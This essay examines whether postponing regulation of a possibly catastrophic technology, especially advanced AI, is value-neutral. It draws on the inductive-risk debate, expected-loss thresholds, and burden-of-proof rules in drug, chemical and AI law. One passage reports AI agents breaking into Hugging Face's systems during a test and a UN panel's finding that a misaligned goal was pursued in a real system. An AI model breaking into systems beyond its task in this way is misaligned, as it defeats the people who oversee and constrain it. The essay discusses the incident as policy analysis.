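# Is waiting for evidence about catastrophic risk a value-neutral choice?

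## What waiting for evidence means, and three senses of neutral

A waiting policy is a decision to postpone a choice until certain evidence arrives. Governments adopt such policies, openly or tacitly, when someone suspects that a chemical, a drug or a new technology could do great harm and nobody can yet prove whether it would. People who recommend waiting often present it as the option that takes no side, since it seems sensible to withhold judgement until the facts are in. Critics reply that the law permits or forbids the thing in the meantime, and that someone is worse off either way. This dispute has a long history in the philosophy of science and the regulation of hazards, and AI has recently made it urgent.

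Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of research on general-purpose AI that recommends no particular policy. They write that AI systems improve from month to month, while major laws take years and evidence about effects on society is slow to collect. A government that acts early may bring in measures that are useless or even harmful, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed.

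Early action can go wrong here in two ways that are easy to confuse. The technology may turn out to be safe, in which case the restriction gave up its benefits for nothing, or it may turn out to be dangerous but the measure was the wrong one. Only the first is a mistake about the danger. The dilemma also treats restricting a technology as acting and leaving it alone as waiting, which is natural in a survey written for governments, but one can also keep a restriction in place while waiting for evidence.

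### One phrase, two opposite policies

Suppose a company has built a product that may be dangerous. "Wait for the evidence" can mean that the company withholds the product until someone shows it is safe, or that the government holds off on restrictions until someone shows it is dangerous. Both policies respond to the same uncertainty, but in the meantime the first prevents the product's release and the second allows it.

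Both have advocates in AI policy. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects and criticizes several calls to hold back restriction. During the dispute over SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on advanced AI models, Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote to the governor that there was little scientific evidence of such models causing mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and asked for an approach based on empirical evidence. The investor Martin Casado argued that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand the marginal risk, which is the danger AI adds to that of existing computer systems.

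This position is more moderate than "do nothing". Existing law still applies while a government waits, as Casado's wording assumes. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, whom Casper and colleagues also quote, ask for a high standard of evidence only where policy is "highly committal". It is hard to object to requiring better evidence for a heavy and lasting intervention than for a light one.

On the other side, *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a study of states' duties under international law, holds that no authority should allow AI products onto the market until their possible adverse effects are fully understood. *Affirmative safety* (2024) proposes a weaker requirement, that developers provide positive evidence that they understand how their systems work and that their safeguards keep certain risks below an acceptable level. The absence of clear evidence of danger would not be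 enough. *Safety Cases* (2024) cites a proposed California law requiring a "positive safety determination" from developers, and sets out arguments they could use to justify one. Full understanding and acceptable risk are very different requirements, so even people who agree that release should wait for evidence of safety can disagree about the evidence threshold, the strength of evidence at which a decision-maker acts.

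The two camps disagree about the default, meaning what the rules permit or forbid while people gather evidence. When the evidence is inconclusive, "not proven dangerous" and "not proven safe" describe the same state of knowledge. Choosing a default therefore requires a further premise, such as a judgement that one kind of mistake is worse than the other, or a rule about who carries the burden of proof and so loses if the evidence stays inconclusive.

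A policy of waiting must also specify which measures to postpone, because a government can postpone one and adopt another. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. They grant that limited understanding can be a legitimate, though not decisive, reason to postpone substantive regulation. But they think it is a reason to adopt process regulation, such as a duty to register systems whose development exceeds a certain cost or amount of computing power, because such rules help produce the missing evidence. If the rule catches a harmless system, a company does unnecessary paperwork, a burden they call practically negligible compared with the large-scale risks. They may well be right, but their conclusion depends on that comparison between the mistake of regulating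 a harmless system and the mistake of failing to regulate a dangerous one.

### Two errors, and how much anyone knows about their odds

Whenever regulators work with incomplete evidence, they risk both false alarms, where they restrict something safe, and missed dangers, where they fail to restrict something dangerous. In *Is Science Really Value Free and Objective?*, Brown gives the example of scientists assessing whether a chemical is toxic. To decide how much evidence is enough, they must weigh the risk of certifying a harmful chemical as safe against the risk of calling a harmless one toxic and so encouraging needless regulation.

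In the simplest case, each waiting policy exposes people to only one of the two errors while it lasts. If a government keeps a safe product off the market, that is a false alarm, but a missed danger can't occur because nobody is using the product. If the government leaves the product unrestricted, the only possible error is a missed danger. Both errors become possible again only when the waiting ends and someone makes a decision based on the evidence gathered.

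In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a repository of AI models, during an internal cybersecurity test, and OpenAI had not yet released one of the models involved, according to Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*. A default therefore has to specify which activities it covers, and "no deployment" may cover too few, since this model did harm before it was released.

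The same episode is a fair test of whether new evidence ends this kind of argument. In February, Bengio and colleagues had written that current systems lacked the capabilities for a loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. By September, a United Nations scientific panel co-chaired by Bengio was reporting, according to Hindustan Times, that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together in a real system that summer. The panel also used a more practical definition of loss of control, that humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop a system. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, Bengio called for immediate action. President Trump wrote the same month that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to the Center for AI Safety's *The US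 and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*. Rivalry between states and dislike of international control probably explain part of that gap, so it shouldn't be read as purely a disagreement about errors. Still, the two men favored opposite defaults after a good deal of evidence had arrived within a few months.

How people can reason about the two errors depends on what they know about the odds. An insurer with decades of fire records does not know whether a given house will burn, but can give a well-founded probability that it will. Decision theorists call this risk. Under deep uncertainty, people cannot justify or agree on a single probability. Much of the debate about advanced AI takes place under deep uncertainty or close to it. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) notes that experts differ by orders of magnitude on when AI will reach given levels of capability, and that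 abilities can emerge abruptly.

People use deep uncertainty, like plain ignorance, to argue both for waiting and for acting. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in a passage that Casper and colleagues quote, say that estimating the probability of a catastrophe from human-level AI is not meaningful, and argue that policymakers should not act on speculative estimates. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* expresses a similar doubt about prediction but calls for states to prepare their responses well before any danger threshold is crossed. It also shows how a planning rule can decide the question without anyone noticing. Britain's national risk assessment excludes emerging risks that lie more than two years ahead or that assessors rate as less likely than once in 100,000 years. A hazard whose likelihood nobody can assess is hard to include in such an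 assessment, and plans based on the assessment omit the hazards it leaves out.

### Three senses of "neutral"

Calling waiting "neutral" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the others.

**Value-free.** On this reading, one can justify the policy without any value judgement at all. Douglas (2013), in *The Irreducible Complexity of Objectivity*, describes a matching ideal for scientific reasoning, which bans all values from the process, and sets it apart from a more modest one that she calls detachment. A detached reasoner does not let wishes or fears take the place of evidence. Hardly anyone disputes that, and I suspect—

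though it would be hard to measure—that much of the appeal of "wait for the evidence" comes from there. But detachment is compatible with judging some errors to be worse than others, and Douglas thinks it rational to do so. A person can be scrupulous about the facts and still need a value judgement to decide what to do before they are complete.

Every policy on catastrophic risk depends on the value judgement that catastrophes are bad, so the claim that waiting is value-free is trivially false if taken literally. The narrower claim worth testing is that one can justify a waiting policy without judging how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed danger.

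**Even-handed.** In this sense, a policy is neutral if it favours neither error. This depends on how the policy works, not on the reasons for adopting it. Favouring neither error could mean producing both equally often, treating each as one mistake of equal gravity, or giving a unit of loss the same weight whichever error causes it. When the errors differ in size, a policy can meet one of these standards and fail another. A smoke alarm that goes off for burnt toast as often as it misses a fire is even-handed about frequency, but it is a bad design, because a missed fire does much more harm than a false alarm.

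**Mutually acceptable.** In this last sense, a policy is neutral if people with different values could all accept it. Douglas uses "value-neutral" in a sense close to this, to mean taking a balanced, or "reflectively centrist", position among values when they have to enter and none is clearly better. Such a position contains values but avoids the extremes. Where its centre lies depends on which views one includes in the range, and people in a dispute over catastrophe often disagree about that too.

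Political philosophers encounter a similar ambiguity when they debate whether a state should be neutral between its citizens' ways of life. *Liberal Neutrality* distinguishes limits on the reasons that may justify state action from a requirement that policies have neutral effects. *Liberal Neutrality and State Support for Religion* finds neutrality of justification or of aim more plausible than neutrality of effects. *Neutrality, Political* points out that a principle of neutrality based on equality or individual autonomy cannot be neutral about all values. Similarly, a policy of waiting might be acceptable to people with very different outlooks because they share a value that supports it, but that would not make the policy value-free.

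Criminal trials show that a rule can be neutral in one sense but not in another. A court must acquit unless the prosecution proves guilt beyond reasonable doubt. This rule is not even-handed, because it guards more against convicting an innocent person than against acquitting a guilty one, and people usually defend it on moral grounds. Yet people who agree on little else accept it. Tossing a coin between a ban and free use would give each option the same chance, but very few people would accept that for a technology that might kill thousands. So showing that waiting leans towards one error, or that it rests on values, does not settle whether it is neutral. The following sections test waiting policies against each of the three senses.

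### The ten-year example

The later comparisons use an invented case. A new technology has a 5% chance of being dangerous. If it is dangerous and in free use, it causes one catastrophe within ten years, equally likely in any year, that does 1,000 units of harm. Restricting the technology prevents all of this harm. If the technology is safe, restricting it loses 2 units of benefits a year, or 20 over the ten years. If it is dangerous, restricting it loses nothing on balance.

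| Policy for all ten years | Technology is safe (95% chance) | Technology is dangerous (5% chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Free use | 0 | 1,000 (missed danger) |
| Restriction | 20 (false alarm) | 0 |

The example assumes that restriction works perfectly. This leaves out the useless or harmful measures that Bengio and colleagues worry about, so the example favors early action more than many real cases do. The units also involve a value judgment, because they put a catastrophe and ten years of lost benefits on a single scale. Someone who thinks that no amount of convenience can offset a mass loss of life would reject the table whatever numbers it contained. The example also treats the decision as one under risk, since it relies on a figure of 5% that nobody could supply under deep uncertainty.

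## How much proof counts as enough

Whether the 5% chance of danger in the ten-year example justifies a restriction depends on the evidence threshold. Advice to wait "until the evidence is in" leaves that threshold unstated and assumes the evidence will eventually be conclusive, which it rarely is for an uncertain hazard. Someone therefore has to decide how much evidence short of certainty is enough, and philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s over whether anyone can do so without making a value judgement.

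### Rudner's argument

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, gave the best-known argument that nobody can. Philosophers now call it the argument from inductive risk, after the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis on inconclusive evidence. Rudner thought that earlier attempts to find values in science had been too weak. People do value having a science at all, they choose which problems to study, and scientists have prejudices like everyone else. But a defender of value-free science can answer that such choices come before the scientific work begins, and that a good scientist tries to keep prejudice out of it. Rudner wanted a value judgement that even a perfect scientist could not avoid. His reasoning runs as follows:

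1. Scientists, as part of their job, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a scientific hypothesis.
3. So a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it must be depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be.

Scientists make value judgements as scientists, and not only as citizens or parents, when they decide how much evidence is enough to accept a hypothesis. People would demand high confidence before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of some toxic ingredient, because a mistake could kill someone. They would settle for less before accepting that a batch of machine-stamped belt buckles is not defective.

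Rudner also mentions a catastrophic case, the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. He writes that it would be interesting to know what probability its scientists required for the hypothesis that no uncontrollable chain reaction would occur, why they thought that probability was high enough, and whether they ever put the question to themselves in this form. His argument is about what accepting a hypothesis involves, and he says that nobody can settle by reflection alone what scientists actually think.

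### Where the threshold falls

Rudner offered no formula, but one follows from the loss table of the ten-year example if the decision-maker wants the lowest expected loss. Call the cost of a false alarm F, the cost of a missed danger N, and the probability of danger p. Restriction then has an expected loss of (1 − p) × F and free use one of p × N, so restriction is the better choice when

p × N > (1 − p) × F,

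which rearranges to

p > F / (F + N).

With F at 20 and N at 1,000, the threshold is 20/1,020, or about 2%. A 5% chance of danger is well above that. At that probability, the expected loss is 19 units (95% of 20) under restriction and 50 units (5% of 1,000) under free use.

Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so doubling both leaves the threshold where it was.

| How bad a missed danger is | Restrict when the probability of danger exceeds |
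|---|---|
| 50 times as bad as a false alarm (the ten-year example) | about 2% |
| 10 times as bad | about 9% |
| Equally bad | 50% |
| One-nineteenth as bad | 95% |

Someone might want to be 95% certain of the danger before restricting anything. Setting F / (F + N) equal to 0.95 gives F = 19 × N, so this demand is optimal only if a false alarm is 19 times as bad as a missed danger. In the ten-year example, a false alarm would have to do 19,000 units of harm instead of 20. Alternatively, if a false alarm still did 20 units of harm, the catastrophe could do only about 1, roughly what people lose by going without the technology for six months. It is hard to imagine anyone believing that a catastrophe would do so little harm.

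However, the calculation applies only to people who want to minimize expected loss. An official might hold that the state has no right to restrict what people do without strong proof of harm, whatever the expected losses. That is also a value judgement, but it concerns liberty and does not require believing that false alarms are 19 times as bad as catastrophes. A government's inaction is not enough to infer its values either, because the government may think the danger is less likely than 2%. The calculation is also based on a decision that stays fixed for ten years, although new evidence might arrive sooner and be worth waiting for. It therefore counts only against people who accept the table and the 5% figure, expect to learn nothing useful soon, and still demand 95%.

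A 50% threshold has some appeal as a compromise, and it is even-handed in that it treats each mistake as equally grave. But in the ten-year example it would leave the technology in free use at a 49% chance of danger, where the expected loss is 490 units, compared with about 10 under restriction. The 2% threshold is even-handed in a different sense, because it gives a unit of loss the same weight whichever mistake causes it.

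The formula also helps clarify the dispute between those who want proof of danger and those who want proof of safety. Restricting use whenever the chance of danger exceeds 2% is the same policy as permitting it only when the chance of safety is at least 98%, which is how Rudner would treat the toxic drug. If the two camps agreed on the probability of danger and the size of the possible losses, and both wanted to minimize expected loss, they would have no reason to disagree.

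How much proof is enough also depends on the proposed measure. The formula supports Bommasani and his co-authors, who want better evidence for "highly committal" policies. If restriction cost 200 units instead of 20, the threshold would rise to about 17%. A light measure, such as a duty to register, might cost 0.2 units and prevent only a tenth of the harm. N would then be 100, and the threshold would fall to about 0.2%. A person can therefore consistently say that the evidence justifies registration but not a ban, and a claim that the evidence is not yet good enough is incomplete unless it names the measure.

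### A 5% significance level is not a 95% probability

Researchers often call a result statistically significant if it passes a test at the 5% level, which means that where there is no real effect, the test will wrongly report one 5% of the time. The probability that a reported effect is real also depends on how common real effects are and how good the test is at finding them. So the 5% convention doesn't show that scientists ordinarily require 95% certainty. Rudner himself explains the 5% level incorrectly in a footnote, as a willingness to be wrong "once every twenty times", without adding that this rate applies only where there is no real effect.

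Suppose regulators test 1,000 technologies like the one in the ten-year example, of which 50 are dangerous and 950 are safe. Their test uses the 5% significance level and detects 80% of the dangerous technologies. It will flag 40 dangerous technologies and about 48 safe ones, so a flagged technology has roughly a 46% chance of being dangerous. A government that insisted on a 95% probability of danger would leave a flagged technology unrestricted despite the significant result, even though 46% is more than twenty times the threshold that the costs support.

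About 912 technologies pass the test, and 10 of them are dangerous. The chance that a passing technology is dangerous is therefore about 1.1%, below the 2% threshold, so free use is reasonable. With a weaker test that detects only half of the dangerous technologies, about 928 pass and 25 of them are dangerous, or about 2.7%. Free use is then the wrong choice, even though the study used the same 5% significance level and found no significant evidence of danger. A regulator learns little from a report of "no significant effect" without knowing how likely the study was to detect one.

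Choosing a significance level involves a trade-off between errors, and Rudner quotes a statistics textbook's remark that there is "nothing sacred" about the usual levels. But a ratio of 19 to 1 comes from requiring 95% probability, not from a 5% significance level.

### Leaving the values to someone else

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis would require weighing how bad a mistake would be. He concluded that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all, because they cannot know which mistakes to weigh. His example is the hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. A doctor who wants to inoculate children needs more confidence in that hypothesis than a vet who wants to inoculate pet monkeys, and nothing in the hypothesis indicates who will get the vaccine. Applying the standard for the most demanding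 use would not help, because it would be too strict for every other use. Jeffrey argued that scientists should instead report a probability and let the doctor and the vet each decide whether to use the vaccine.

Jeffrey did not find this fully satisfactory, because it assumes a sound theory of how evidence fixes probabilities and looks nothing like ordinary science. Physics books, for example, list Maxwell's equations, the basic laws of electromagnetism, without attaching a degree of confirmation.

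Still, it is a good way to divide the work of dealing with hazards. Scientists supply p, and the public or its representatives supply F and N. People who disagree about how much a catastrophe matters could all use the same 5%, so the scientific report would be neutral in the sense that they could all accept it. The decision still involves a value judgement, but everyone can see it.

Rudner had anticipated this proposal. He argued that a scientist who determines that the probability is p has accepted the hypothesis that it is p, and that accepting a hypothesis takes a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept any hypotheses, including those about probabilities, but he counted the objection among the weightiest against his view and allowed that such difficulties might be fatal to it. Douglas makes the same point as Rudner in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*,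 arguing that anyone who estimates an uncertainty has to judge whether the estimate is reliable enough, so the value judgement moves from the hypothesis to the estimate, where it is harder to see. She writes that, to her knowledge, Rudner's critics had not addressed this problem, although Jeffrey had done so in a few lines.

Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025) argue in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?* that the regress stops quickly in practice. A well-run study puts fairly precise bounds on random error, and researchers guard against systematic error with control groups, blinding and replication. Some sources of error will remain unknown, but nobody can hold scientists responsible for those. This argument is persuasive for a repeatable laboratory experiment, but less so for a technology that nobody has yet used on a large scale, where unknown sources of error may account for most of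 the uncertainty. Even if scientists are not to blame for these errors, a regulator still has to decide how much room to leave for them.

Scientists may not need to give a precise probability. Betz, in *In defence of the value free ideal*, argues that they can avoid value-laden decisions by making uncertainties explicit and wording their findings carefully. A sufficiently hedged claim, he reasons, is beyond reasonable doubt, so scientists need not consider how bad it would be if it were wrong. His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. Hedging can mean qualifying a claim, making it conditional on an assumption, or presenting several interpretations of ambiguous data. *To Hedge or Not to Hedge* defends the practice in public justification when the unhedged claim would depend on evaluative standards that few people share.

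*The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, a reply to Betz, contends that even the IPCC still has to "translate" its claims. A hedged report might not be enough for a decision. Suppose a panel studying the technology in the ten-year example reports that the probability of danger lies between 1% and 10%. An official whose threshold is 20% can leave the technology alone, and one whose threshold is 0.5% can restrict it. But the costs in the example put the threshold at 2%, inside the range, so an official who accepts those costs has to go beyond what the panel was willing to say. Widening the range to reduce the risk of error would leave even more officials in that position.

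### Believing and acting

Isaac Levi defended the view, in *Must the scientist make value judgements?* (1984, first published 1960), that scientists can accept and reject hypotheses while keeping their own preferences and values out of the inference. Rudner and Jeffrey thought this combination impossible. In *On the Seriousness of Mistakes* (1962), Levi considered the claim that accepting a hypothesis is nothing more than acting on it with some objective in view. He tentatively concluded that modern statistics does not require this reading.

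A person can be convinced that a gun is unloaded and still refuse to point it at anyone. The belief depends on the evidence, while the refusal depends on what would happen if the belief were wrong. If Levi is right, the seriousness of a mistake affects what people should do, and Rudner was wrong to say that it also affects what scientists should believe.

Norton (2021), in *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values*, similarly distinguishes two senses of "scientist". In the narrow sense, a scientist investigates nature and reports what the evidence supports, whatever the consequences for people. Most research is like this. Physicists who accept that electrons are spin-half particles, for example, have no human consequences to weigh. Norton suggests it would be absurd to expect Niels Bohr to have adjusted his standard of evidence for the 1913 model of the atom because later physics made bombs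 possible. In the broader sense, a scientist also considers how the work affects society. Norton says that scientists who advised the leaders of the Manhattan Project about the danger of their test were acting in this broader role, and he agrees that ethical judgement belongs there.

Uygun Tunç and Tunç challenge Rudner's argument in its most general form. They deny that scientists' thresholds are arbitrary and so need ethical values to set them. Particle physicists demand much stronger results than psychologists, but Uygun Tunç and Tunç attribute this to differences between the fields, such as sample sizes and the proportion of hypotheses likely to be true. Social scientists with opposed political outlooks test their claims at the same 5% level. A shared standard also lets people compare and combine results, which would be difficult if every study set its own.

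They also warn that once values are allowed to affect the threshold of proof, it is unclear what limits their influence. Someone could raise the threshold until no evidence was good enough for a finding they disliked, or lower it until almost any data would support one they wanted. The warning applies equally to people who want early restriction and people who want delay. But they grant that policymakers can sometimes rationally act on opinions that are merely plausible, and that moral considerations may override the demand for knowledge when a failure to act would cause harm.

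So even the defenders of value-free science do not claim that policy can be value-free. Jeffrey's own account of rational choice multiplies probabilities by the values of outcomes, which is where the threshold formula comes from. He also illustrates why a probability alone does not settle a decision. Someone betting on whether the ice on a lake will hold can adjust the stake to match their confidence, but a skater cannot fall in only part way if the ice breaks. A regulator given a probability of 5% is often in the skater's position. A limited release allows some adjustment, but deciding how limited it should be again requires weighing the two errors.

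The separation of belief from action also counts against the popular policy of doing nothing until the science is settled. Levi, like Uygun Tunç and Tunç, argues that researchers set their standards to serve the growth of knowledge. It makes sense for them to be slow to accept a new claim, because later work will build on it and because an open question in a journal usually hurts nobody. A government that waits for the same standard to be met before imposing restrictions is using it for a purpose it was not designed for. The government may have good practical reasons to do so, for instance that a widely recognized standard is harder for officials to manipulate. But these are reasons about how to govern, and even if the scientific standard is neutral, using it does not make the policy neutral.

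### Values already in the evidence

Jeffrey's division of labor works only if the probability given to the decision-maker does not already depend on value judgements. Douglas doubts that this is possible. Her main example is a 1978 study in which researchers gave three groups of rats different doses of dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product, and kept a fourth group as a control. After two years they examined slides of the rats' livers for tumors. Over the next fourteen years, three other groups of researchers re-examined the same slides and came to different conclusions about how many rats had liver cancer.

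Some slides were evidently hard to classify, but pathologists still have to classify them. Counting too many as healthy leads to weak rules, and counting too many as cancerous leads to needless ones. Douglas reports that an industry-sponsored re-evaluation in the 1990s helped weaken water-quality standards in Maine.

Similar choices arise throughout a study. Toxicologists must decide whether to assume that a carcinogen has some dose below which it does no harm, and the data often fit either assumption. Epidemiologists often rely on death certificates, which are unreliable for certain rare cancers. The error rate isn't well known, so they can't carry a precise margin of error through to the final result. In the ten-year example, a few such choices could move the estimated probability of danger from 3% to 1.5%, which is below the 2% threshold. The officials waiting for the figure might never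 learn that these choices had lowered it.

Douglas concludes that scientists should consider the consequences of error when they make these choices, because everyone else has to. Emergency room doctors, for example, accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack. Scientists could be exempt if the search for truth outweighed every other good, but societies limit experiments on human subjects, which shows that they don't think it does. Outside overseers could consider the consequences instead, but she thinks the drawbacks would outweigh the benefits.

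Douglas's conclusion creates a problem for anyone using the threshold formula, because the same value judgment can be counted twice. Suppose a pathologist classifies doubtful slides as cancerous because missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm, and a regulator then applies a 2% threshold for the same reason. The resulting policy is more cautious than either of them would endorse. The reverse can happen if a scientist worried about needless regulation passes a low estimate to an official with the same worry. When the doubtful cases are few and known, it is probably better to report the result under both readings and let the decision-maker see the difference, which is closer to Betz's view than to Douglas's. Reporting both becomes impractical when there are dozens of such choices, or when nobody remembers having made them.

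Magnus (2021) examines these forgotten choices in *The scope of inductive risk*. A student whose course requires the 5% level may not know that it trades one kind of error against another. A physicist who orders a Geiger counter from a catalog does not know every compromise in its design. The user of proprietary software may not be able to find out how it makes mistakes. It would be odd to say that these people's conclusions express their own values. Magnus argues that the trade-off is still there, but that it may reflect the values of an institution or of people long gone. He borrows the term "value inertia" for the way an old practice carries such values forward. If someone adopted a practice in haste and others copied it, the trade-off may reflect nobody's values.

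This may be the best explanation of why waiting so often seems neutral to the people who do it. An official who follows a manual's rule to act only on results significant at the 5% level can truthfully report having made no judgement about how bad different errors would be. But on the value-free reading, neutrality depends on how the policy can be justified, and the official's not having made a judgement doesn't justify it. Nor does the manual's age show that its standard suits a possible catastrophe. Magnus thinks institutions need a way to reopen their conventions when values or circumstances change, though constantly reopening all of them would be paralyzing. An agency that adopted a standard for minor hazards and now applies it to catastrophic ones seems to have a clear reason to reopen it.

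### Suspending judgement and doing nothing

A defender of waiting could also reply that Rudner writes as if one must either accept or reject a hypothesis, when one can also suspend judgement. Someone with no settled belief about whether the technology is dangerous has made no mistake about it, however things turn out. If waiting is just suspending judgement, it seems to involve no error whose seriousness anyone needs to assess.

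Magnus thinks that suspending judgement involves a trade-off too, because a person who declines to believe something true misses a truth. Evidence cannot settle how much that matters compared with avoiding a falsehood. This point is fair but modest, because a person could be very wary of false beliefs by intellectual temperament and have no view on how false alarms compare with missed dangers. It seems reasonable to grant that suspended judgement can be neutral between those two errors.

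Officials can suspend judgement about a technology, but some policy still applies while they do. Two officials could agree on everything in the ten-year example, including the 5%, and both suspend judgement about whether the technology is dangerous, yet one might leave it in free use while studies continue and the other might keep it off the market. Their shared beliefs cannot explain why they act differently. During the first year, free use has an expected loss of 5 units (a tenth of the 50 for the whole ten years), and restriction has an expected loss of 1.9 units (95% of 2). The official who chooses free use may have a good reason, but it cannot only be uncertainty about the danger, because the other official is equally uncertain.

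One reason might be that doing harm is worse than allowing it. Many people believe this, and an official who does could give less weight to a catastrophe the government failed to prevent than to losses it imposes by its own order. With these numbers, free use comes out ahead only if the official counts the allowed harm at less than 38% of its full size, since 1.9 is 38% of 5. An official could defend that position, but it is a judgement about how bad the two errors are.

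The other way to get from suspended judgement to inaction is to adopt a rule, such as "do not interfere until you believe there is a danger". But the opposite rule, "do not permit it until you believe it is safe", fits suspended judgement just as well. The case for the first rule is that officials misjudge risks, restrictions burden people who have done nothing wrong, and businesses need to know where they stand. These reasons concern the harm done by interfering wrongly. Someone equally undecided about the facts could reject the rule because they think wrongly permitting a catastrophe would do more harm.

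## What is allowed until the evidence is in

"Do not interfere until you believe there is a danger" and "do not permit it until you believe it is safe" both set a burden of proof, and the choice between them matters when neither side can prove its case. Suppose one government restricts a technology only when someone shows with 95% confidence that it is dangerous, and another permits it only when someone shows with 95% confidence that it is safe. Both restrict it when the chance of danger is above 95% and permit it when the chance is below 5%. Between those figures, nobody can meet either burden, so the first government permits the technology and the second restricts it. The flagged technology in the previous section, with its 46% chance of being dangerous, falls in this range.

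People who minimize expected loss have no such gap, because they restrict when the probability is above 2% and permit when it is below, regardless of who has the burden of proof. But many laws require one party to demonstrate something and keep the status quo until that party does.

Whoever the default favors gains from every delay. If free use is the default in the ten-year example, each inconclusive year lets makers and users keep benefits worth 2 units if the technology is safe, while everyone exposed to it runs a further 0.5% risk of catastrophe. If restriction is the default, the exposed avoid that risk for another year, and makers and users go without the benefits. This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith, but the side that benefits from delay has little reason to settle the question quickly.

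### Medicines and chemicals

American law on new medicines puts the burden of proof on the producer. A company tests a drug in the laboratory and in animals, then in people, and cannot market it until the Food and Drug Administration has reviewed the results and approved it. If the results are ambiguous, the company has to run more trials or give up. The Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group that campaigned to reform chemicals law, calls this approach "presumed guilty until proven innocent" and notes that producers need only show safety for the intended use. While the process lasts, patients who would benefit from a good drug go without it.

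For industrial chemicals, the United States did nearly the reverse under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976, until Congress amended it in 2016. According to GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2007), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to take these steps to restrict a chemical already on sale:

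1. Obtain data. Companies did not have to test an existing chemical unless the EPA issued a formal rule telling them to. For that, it had to show that the available data were insufficient and that the chemical either might pose an unreasonable risk or involved large quantities and substantial exposure.
2. Find a reasonable basis for concluding that the chemical posed an unreasonable risk, after considering its benefits, the substitutes for it and the economic effects of a rule.
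3. Choose the least burdensome measure that would adequately protect people.

If a company then sued, the EPA also had to persuade a court that it had enough evidence. The chemical stayed on sale unless the agency completed this process.

An earlier GAO report, also called *Chemical Regulation*, found that the EPA had required tests for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 or more chemicals already in commerce when reviews began in 1979. GAO reported that by 2009 the agency had restricted only five existing chemicals under the Act. These counts do not show how many of the other chemicals were dangerous, and a low number of restrictions would be correct if few were.

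Asbestos is a stronger example because it is a known human carcinogen. The EPA issued a rule in 1989 to phase out most uses, and a federal appeals court threw it out two years later for lack of "substantial evidence". The agency had spent well over a decade compiling the record behind the rule, which EDF puts at 45,000 pages. The court held that the EPA had not shown that the risk was "unreasonable" as the Act defined it. So even strong evidence that something causes cancer may not be enough to overturn a default if the law requires proof of something more.

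The European Union reversed the burden of proof in *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006), known as REACH. Article 5, headed *No data, no market*, forbids companies to make or sell a substance that needs registration until they have registered it. To register it, they must generate data on the substance, assess its risks, recommend safety measures and send all this to a European agency. Companies that make less than one tonne of a substance a year need not register it, and those that make one to ten tonnes need new toxicity data only if it is a priority substance. For the most worrying chemicals, a company also needs an authorization, which requires showing either that it can adequately control the risks or that the benefits to society outweigh them and no suitable alternative exists.

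REACH is still more permissive than drug approval. A company that has registered an ordinary substance can sell it without first convincing anyone that it is safe, and regulators who want to ban it must base the ban on an assessment of its risks. REACH differs from the old American rules mainly in requiring companies to produce data about a chemical already in commerce if they want to keep selling it. Under the American rules, such a chemical was legal even if nobody had any data about it.

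### The case for a default of freedom

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, base their case against restricting AI on the principle that a government owes people a reason when it limits what they may do. They argue that a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In their view, forecasts of human extinction from AI are such beliefs, because no data or accepted theory supports them. A government that stopped companies from openly releasing their models would be asking them to make a sacrifice for a speculative risk. On this view, people who want the restriction must justify their estimates, and its opponents do not have to prove that AI is safe.

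Narayanan and Kapoor follow this rule in their own essay. They list reasons why forecasters might overestimate the risk but leave out reasons why they might underestimate it, because advocates use high estimates to justify restrictions. They add that low estimates would deserve the same scrutiny if someone used them to argue for restrictions. This is reasonable for a defense lawyer, who need not look for evidence against the client. But a successful defense shows only that nobody has justified the high estimates, and the true risk could still be high.

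The essay recommends that governments act in the meantime, with measures that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. It asks for less justification when the stakes are lower. A reader commenting on the essay asked whether policies shouldn't also be helpful if the risk is high. The question is fair, because requiring a measure to do good even when the risk is negligible rules out any measure whose only value is in preventing a disaster, and would rule out fire insurance too.

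The principle still has a lot in its favor. Governments sometimes misuse their coercive power, and one that could forbid whatever frightened a majority would probably forbid many harmless things. The principle also requires a justification for restrictions that the restricted person could accept, which a calculation of total losses doesn't provide. This makes it the best argument so far for calling a default of freedom neutral, in the sense of mutually acceptable, because its purpose is to let people with different beliefs live under the same laws.

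### The veto of SB 1047

California politicians considered such a default in SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that cost over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test these models for the ability to cause catastrophic harm and take reasonable steps against it. According to the bill's summary, they also could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm.

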